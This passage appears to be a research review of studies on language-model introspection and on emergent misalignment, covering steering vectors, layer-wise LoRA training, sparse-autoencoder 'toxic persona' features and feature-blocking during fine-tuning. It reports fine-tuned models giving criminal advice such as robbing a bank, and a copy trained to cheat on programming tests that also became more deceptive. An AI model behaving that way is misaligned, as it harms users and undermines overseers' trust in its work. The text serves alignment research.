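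Alternatively, the vector may just make words and options related to risk more likely everywhere. A model with such a vector would answer "risk" to the test question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" without using any information about itself. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their vectors with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next word. The closest matches for a vector from training on safe choices included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages, along with the unrelated word "clarinet". For Tokyo, the closest matches were meaningless fragments.

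Asking the steered model to describe somebody else would help test whether it is introspecting. If it also describes its user, or a famously careful character, as risk-seeking, then the vector is probably just promoting the idea of risk. If the steering changes only its description of itself, that would be better evidence for introspection.

### Unrelated vectors and a common mechanism

Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether different behaviors share a single representation of self-report. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on risky choices and insecure code and obtained three vectors from each. The nine cosine similarities between the two sets ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. They describe these as near zero and conclude that self-awareness is represented independently in the two domains.

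The values are small, but larger in magnitude than expected by chance. In a space of about 5,000 dimensions, the width of this model's layers, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.014 in magnitude. Activations are not spread evenly over all directions, so a fair baseline would be higher, and a comparison with vectors from an unrelated task would have provided one. The reported similarities also seem inconsistent. The first principal component of what a rank-1 adapter adds should be b, up to sign, so replacing the insecure-code adapter's b with its component should not change the magnitude of its similarity to the risk adapter's b. Yet the study reports 0.02 with the b vector and −0.27 with the component, perhaps because the researchers measured the components at a different point in the network.

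They then removed each risk vector's component along an insecure-code vector, and the models still described their risk-taking correctly in 92% to 100% of answers. This was almost bound to happen because, even at a similarity of −0.27, the removed component accounts for only 0.27², or about 7%, of the risk vector's squared length.

In a more informative transfer test, the researchers added the risk vectors to a model and asked about its code. 18% to 22% of its answers counted as self-aware, compared with about 85% with the insecure-code vectors. When they added the insecure-code vectors and asked about risk, the figure was 10% or 11%. So the two kinds of vector have different effects, and there doesn't seem to be a single direction that makes a model aware of whatever it has learned.

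The models could still share a mechanism in later layers. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on those layers, although the transfer test makes it unlikely that these two have exactly the same effect. More importantly, a shared mechanism could take different inputs. The vectors for Paris and Tokyo should differ, and adding one should not make a model name the other city, but the same later layers could produce the answer to "Which country is it in?" for both. Similarly, one mechanism could produce descriptions of any learned behavior, using a risk vector in one model and an insecure-code vector in the other. One could test this by disabling the attention heads that a model needs to report its attitude to risk and checking whether it can still describe its code.

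### The same choices with and without accurate self-report

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues taught GPT-4o random preferences, with five weights for each of 100 characters. These preferences carry far more information than a vector that represents "risky". *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family. It calls a report faithful if it matches the model's choices, and grounded if the process behind the choices also causes the report. A report counts as introspection only if it is both, and behavior alone can establish only that it is faithful.

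The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with rank-8 LoRA on every layer. All of the models learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between the weights inferred from their choices and the intended weights. Only the largest showed signs of learning to report the weights. The researchers then tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32-billion-parameter model and continued with the one that scored best on choices and reports together. After 1,000 training steps, the weights inferred from the model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the inferred weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report.

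Judged by their choices alone, these two checkpoints would seem to be nearly the same model, apart from a modest improvement. But a researcher who stopped training at 1,000 steps might conclude that Qwen can't report its preferences. A poor self-report is therefore weak evidence about what a model could do with a little more training on the same task.

An inaccurate report is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. In this single run, when the checkpoints could reason in writing before they answered, their reports were comparatively accurate throughout, without the early collapse. The early model must have had usable information about its preferences that it couldn't state directly. For example, it could have imagined some choices and worked out the weights from those. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports correlated *negatively* with choices. A model with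 no information about its random weights would score about zero, so these models had some information about their preferences and reported it backwards.

The delay before self-reports became accurate may be specific to Qwen. The researchers again tried 15 combinations of model size and settings with Gemma 4, and only runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced both good choices and accurate reports. In those runs, the two improved together. In the other runs with good choices, report accuracy never rose above 0.3. GPT-4o's reports had correlated with its learned weights at .54 after training on 50 different choices per character, whereas Qwen had been trained on about 320 per character by step 1,000 and its reports were still poor. So the timing doesn't carry over to closed models. It does seem likely that in closed models, too, good choices don't guarantee accurate reports, and ordinary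 training settings can affect whether reports are accurate.

### Early and late layers

To find where the preferences were stored, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B one after another, first from the bottom up and then from the top down, and noted the layer at which half of the effect had gone. This point came 5 or 6 layers earlier for the faithful checkpoint than for the other checkpoint. They suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for later layers to put it into words. But the two checkpoints differ by 2,000 training steps, which may have changed much else.

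Training only some of the layers is a better test, because it controls where the model can store the preferences. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and when the researchers trained all of them, its reports were inaccurate. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, the reports were much more accurate, and the choices still correlated with the intended weights at 0.75 or more. A smaller adapter might have helped by limiting overfitting, so they also tried training only the last 20 layers. This adapts as many layers as training the first 20, but the reports' correlation with the choices was about zero, so the improvement depended on which layers were trained rather than how many.

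This may help explain why Gemma 3 12B did better on Functions and Locations when Wang and colleagues trained one layer than when they trained all of them.

| Model | What the test asks for | All layers trained | Only some layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | the function 3x + 2 | almost no success | good from one early or middle layer |
| Gemma 3 12B | the city Tokyo | almost no success | some success from one of layers 14 to 16 |
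| Gemma 3 12B | its attitude to risk | good | equally good from one layer between about 20 and 30 |
| Gemma 2, Qwen2.5-Coder | its own behavior | good | about as good from one layer |
| Qwen3-14B | random preference weights | inaccurate | better from the first 10 to 20 layers, zero or negative from late layers |

Wang and colleagues suspected overfitting, but the Qwen result suggests that a model trained on all layers stores too much of what it learns in late layers, where it helps with the training task and little else. The best single layers in Gemma were 2 for the function, 15 for Tokyo and 22 for risk, all in the first half of the network. But the all-layer runs also trained three matrices per layer instead of one, so which layers were trained wasn't the only difference. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites a related finding that traits transfer more strongly when training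 updates an early layer.

Training all of a model's weights doesn't always have this effect. Mehri and Schütze did so for 20 epochs, and many of the new pairings still generalized. This may be because Munich already had a rich representation in the early layers, so training only had to attach an animal to it. A new code name has no such representation, so training has to add the information in layers early enough for the rest of the network to use. This would also explain why the models could describe their attitude to risk whichever way they were trained, since risk is a familiar concept.

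GPT-3.5 succeeded on the tasks that Gemma failed when all of Gemma's layers were trained. OpenAI may adapt only certain layers or use settings that prevent overfitting, or GPT-3.5 may store new information in early layers even when all its layers are trained. We can't tell which explanation is right from its behavior. Still, this line of work has come closest to inferring a location from behavior. If accurate reports require information in early or middle layers, then GPT-4o's reports suggest that it stored its random preferences there. That inference depends on GPT-4o working like Qwen3. Atkinson and colleagues found the same early location in a faithful Gemma 4 model, which supports the inference slightly, but results from two families of open models are limited evidence about a closed one.

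### Whether choices and reports use the same weights

Finally, Atkinson and colleagues tested the shared-cause claim. They froze the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a rank-2 adapter on top of each to learn one new character's preferences. Both adapters in a pair had the same data and starting point. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well (at least 0.9) but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately (above 0.9, versus below 0.3 for the other).

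For each adapter they estimated how much every part of it contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They turned the adapter up from off to fully on in K = 7 steps. If δ is what the adapter adds at one place in the network and L measures how far the model's predictions are from those with the adapter fully on, the score for that place is

$$a = \sum_{t}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_t^{(k)}\odot\nabla_t L(\beta_k)$$

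where t runs over the tokens, β_k is the adapter's strength at step k, the gradient is with respect to what the adapter adds, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Joining the scores from all places gives one long list for choices and another for reports. A high cosine similarity between the lists means that the same parts of the adapter matter for both.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both choices and reports. In the unfaithful models, layer 38 was still the most important for reports, but layer 49 was the most important for choices, so the reports may have depended on a layer that the preferences mostly bypassed.

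These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervention. They ranked an adapter's matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the *other* task returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the faithful adapters. This could mean that the two tasks share more weights, or only that any small set of matrices produces more of the effect in these adapters.

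This is the best evidence so far that accurate reports of learned preferences can share a cause with the choices they describe. It supports the more generous interpretation of Plunkett's results on GPT-4o, which the behavioral evidence had neither confirmed nor ruled out. But all 32 faithful models were built on one checkpoint and all 32 unfaithful models on another. Any other change between steps 1,000 and 3,000 would affect every pair, so the pairs are not 32 independent tests of what makes a report faithful.

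A comparison within one checkpoint avoids this problem. At step 1,000, the model reported some characters' preferences much better than others', and choices and reports shared only slightly more of the adapter for the characters it reported better. The correlation was 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the confidence interval almost reached zero. Most of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from something about the checkpoints that this measure captures only indirectly.

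The method also can't reliably classify a single model. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If the scores in each group were roughly bell-shaped, a cut-off of 0.2 would correctly identify about 70% of the faithful models and 88% of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues regard a high score as sufficient evidence that a model's reports are faithful, but this seems too strong. A model that reliably reported its preferences backwards, as the smaller Qwen models tended to, might use the same weights for both tasks and still be wrong.

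A low score is also ambiguous. The researchers suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that has learned to make its choices and, separately, to describe them accurately. If such models exist, no comparison of GPT-4o's reports with its choices could distinguish them from models that introspect.

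## Emergent misalignment examined from the inside

Betley and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o had generalized from the apparent intent behind the insecure code it was trained on, but they could not look inside the model. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's activations before and after this kind of training in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. This comparison is the clearest case so far of a provider using a closed model's activations to check an inference made by outside researchers.

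They also found the effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in a single field made copies of GPT-4o broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code did. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

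### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's activations rarely has a clear meaning. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few fixed directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k\,d_k$$

Here d_k is the direction of feature k, z_k is how strongly that feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant. "Sparse" means that nearly all the z_k are zero. If feature 1 stood for sarcasm and feature 2 for medicine, a sarcastic remark about a doctor might come out as roughly 3d₁ + 2d₂. Training adjusts the directions and the rule that computes the strengths until the sum reproduces h as closely as possible. People don't choose the features in advance, but work out after training what each one seems to stand for.

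OpenAI's autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any one token. (The paper calls them latents, a use of the word unrelated to hidden values.) The researchers trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the pretrained version before it is trained to be a chat assistant. They did not retrain it on the misaligned copies, so it can describe them only in terms of features learned from the base model. If fine-tuning had created a new concept, the autoencoder would have missed it or represented it as a mixture of old ones.

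### The features that changed in GPT-4o

The researchers measured each feature's average strength, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by their average increase across nine misaligned copies and kept the top 1,000. Then they added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it made the model misaligned. For the 40 most effective features, they looked for the largest addition that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They ended up with ten features that could make GPT-4o misaligned when added and make the misaligned copies better behaved when subtracted.

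The most effective was feature 10, named for its rank by increase. It activates most on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". With this feature added, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. When asked for one wish, it named control over everybody's lives. Six of the other nine features concern sarcasm or something similar, such as satirical bad advice, scathing reviews and understatement. The last three respond to fiction or first-person writing. None of the nine features that increased more than the toxic persona made the final list, so the size of a feature's increase is a poor guide to its importance.

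The change in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the normal ones in this comparison. For the top features, the average activation on a single prompt was often enough to tell them apart. These results are weaker evidence that the features would work on new models, because the researchers had chosen the features using some of the same misaligned copies.

Another experiment suggests why training strengthens the toxic persona. When the researchers added the persona to the original GPT-4o without any training, the model became better at predicting every set of wrong advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. A shift toward this character therefore helps with the narrow task by itself, as expected if Betley and colleagues were right that the model learns what kind of assistant would give such replies.

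OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined the features that had decreased most. Several related to helpful assistants and were causally linked to aligned behavior. The misaligned copies had therefore lost some of the helpful assistant character, in addition to gaining some of another.

### The same comparison in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) trains four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. It compares each misaligned copy with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, which removes changes that come from the subject matter alone.

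Most of the 200 features that increased most had no apparent connection to alignment and were for things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But the same few relevant groups increased in all four models: jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model past its restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity decreased.

The researchers picked about 30 promising features per model and added them one at a time. About 20% caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Three features in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of misalignment on the same prompt, including megalomania and rigid views about gender. As in GPT-4o, the size of a feature's increase did not predict how large an effect adding it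 would have.

Vetter and colleagues then used a method called data attribution to investigate what kind of text these features come from. They ran the models on a million web pages from an open pretraining collection and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 features. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking political blog posts. Because the four models' own pretraining data is not public, this method identifies the kind of text that activates a feature, not the text that created it.

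Training on such pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. When the researchers trained each model on a feature's top 1,000 pages, the feature became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, but the models mostly produced text resembling web pages. Training on a cleaned-up question-and-answer version gave at most 4.6% misaligned answers, with 32% of answers incoherent. But when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same pages, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence, compared with 4.0% misalignment for pairs based on random pages. The content evidently matters, but so does the form, perhaps because the model has to learn that the assistant is now the villain.

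### What a feature label establishes

A label such as "toxic persona" starts as a summary, often written by another language model, of the texts that activate a feature most strongly. It describes what those texts have in common, but not what activates the feature more moderately in ordinary answers or how later layers use it.

Wang and colleagues gave more evidence for their label than most do. If the feature stands for a character, it should respond more to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character than to other jailbreaks. Given one prompt of each kind, the feature was stronger on the roleplay jailbreak 93% of the time. The result of adding the feature also fits the label. But this evidence doesn't settle whether GPT-4o represents *itself* as a toxic character or only represents a toxic character's speech, since both would produce the same villainous text.

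Labels have some predictive value. In three of the four models, Vetter and colleagues also tested 50 random features per model from the same pool of features with large increases. At their best settings, the random features caused misalignment in an average of at most 0.2% of answers, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen largely by label. But about four out of five features with promising labels had little effect, and in GPT-4o a feature with the unhelpful label "misc. fiction/narration" was among the final ten.

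The number of labels is even less informative. An autoencoder with fewer features might have merged several kinds of sarcasm into one, and one with more might have split the toxic persona into a bully and a dictator. The model's activations would be the same either way, so finding ten features doesn't mean the model has ten separate variables.

### Directions shared between fine-tunes

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) also looked for a common cause, but without an autoencoder. They took a misaligned model's average activations on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned answers. Adding this direction to a normal model made it misaligned, as Wang and colleagues recount, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The directions from models trained on different data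 were also very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

This may be weaker evidence for a single cause than it looks, because the training sets had a lot in common. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that all of them consisted of requests for advice. They used the same method to extract directions from models trained on other kinds of data, including insecure code and odd aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code with the same content.

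| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

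Low similarity alone is weak evidence, as the steering vectors in Gemma showed. The removal test provides stronger evidence. Removing Olmo's own direction after medical training reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A random direction would have been a useful comparison, since removing almost anything important might make a model behave worse. The insecure-code direction may also capture format as well as misalignment. If a model trained on code tends to answer in code, its aligned and misaligned answers could differ partly in format.

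Nadaf found a shared structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any misaligned training. He had the model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference overlapped heavily across four fields, including code.

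He then removed these directions from the activations throughout training on bad advice. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the targeted directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the model trained without them also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the result doesn't separate the cause of the broad misalignment from the ability to give bad advice. When he removed the directions only after training, about two-thirds of the misalignment remained.

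### Blocking the features during training

If a few features cause the broad misalignment, preventing them from increasing should keep it from developing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose 20 features by a procedure similar to OpenAI's, after training a copy on bad financial advice. Then they trained fresh copies with a penalty added to the usual loss. For features that had increased in the misaligned copy, the penalty is

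$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k^{\text{new}} - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2\right]$$

which is zero unless a feature becomes stronger than it was in the original model. A mirror-image term covers features that had decreased. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned. Setting the penalty weight λ to 1,000 reduced this to 21%. Setting it to 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. With an intermediate λ, penalizing the same 20 features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of training data, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random features did not help.

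Unlike Nadaf's model, these copies still learned to give the bad advice, only about 4% less reliably than without the penalty. A model can therefore learn the narrow task with less of the broad misalignment, and the 20 features matter much more for the misalignment than for the task.

With more epochs, however, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when the researchers froze the later layers, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to work around the blocked one. It disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. So the cause was still passing through that layer, in directions the 20 features didn't cover. A new search there found other features that could produce misalignment, and blocking both sets kept it lower.

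This could mean that the model has several ways of being misaligned and learned another when the first was blocked. Or the model could have one broad representation of a bad character, and the 20 features captured only part of it. The results fit both explanations, but either way the selected features were not the whole cause.

### One character or several

The activations suggest that a mixture of features causes the misalignment. A toxic persona feature was more active in all the misaligned copies of GPT-4o that OpenAI examined, which supports the idea of a shared cause. But adding that feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making more factual errors, whereas copies trained on bad advice did both. A sarcasm feature produced the factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehavior of any fine-tuned copy.

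The mixture also depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice activated satire features more, and those copies gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice activated the feature for understatement. Insecure code had the most unusual pattern in both features and behavior, which fits the low similarities in Olmo. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect with this dataset, which seems to be the least typical one.

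Li and colleagues reject the idea of an evil persona. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more misaligned answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and picked the best layer, and both choices tend to strengthen the correlation. When they told the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was only −0.08.

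That average combines four models whose correlations under the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 under the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two were indistinguishable by this measure. The result is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere. It's compatible with a character that appears more readily in contexts resembling the training data, as in the fishing and maritime questions of Dubiński and colleagues.

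The idea that fine-tuning merely erodes safety training has less support. OpenAI has a version of GPT-4o that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning it on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, though, so fine-tuning could cause misalignment partly by weakening that role.

### What outsiders could have predicted

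Betley and colleagues used behavior alone to infer, broadly correctly, that the model had learned something about the speaker that went beyond code. Outsiders could also have sorted the answers into categories and discovered that different bad data lead to different kinds of misbehavior. They could hardly have predicted that so many of the important features would concern sarcasm, or that insecure code and medical advice would give nearly perpendicular directions in Olmo.

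The toxic persona feature also became more active in cases where the usual test found no misalignment. When OpenAI mixed wrong answers into correct training data, the feature's activity rose noticeably at 5% wrong answers, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25% wrong answers for health advice and 75% for code. A copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests also scored zero for misalignment, but the feature was more active in it than in a comparison copy. Further tests showed that the cheating copy was also more deceptive. Someone without access to the model's internals could have run those tests too, but would have had less reason to.

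Training on human-written answers, even harmless ones, could make GPT-4o slightly misaligned and incoherent within ten steps, while the toxic persona stayed nearly inactive. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect. The misalignment score alone would not have distinguished it from the other cases, but the incoherence was a visible clue.

A misaligned model retrained on good data can seem more fully repaired than it is. OpenAI trained the copy that had learned from insecure code for 35 more steps of four examples each. Secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which was one ambiguous answer, and good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that a few good examples erased misalignment almost at once, but notes that such swings may partly reflect artifacts of the data and the evaluation.

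In the copy retrained on health advice, the toxic persona weakened but stayed above its original level. This copy was also more likely to write insecure code than the copy retrained on secure code. A customer who asked it only the standard questions would have had little reason to suspect either problem.
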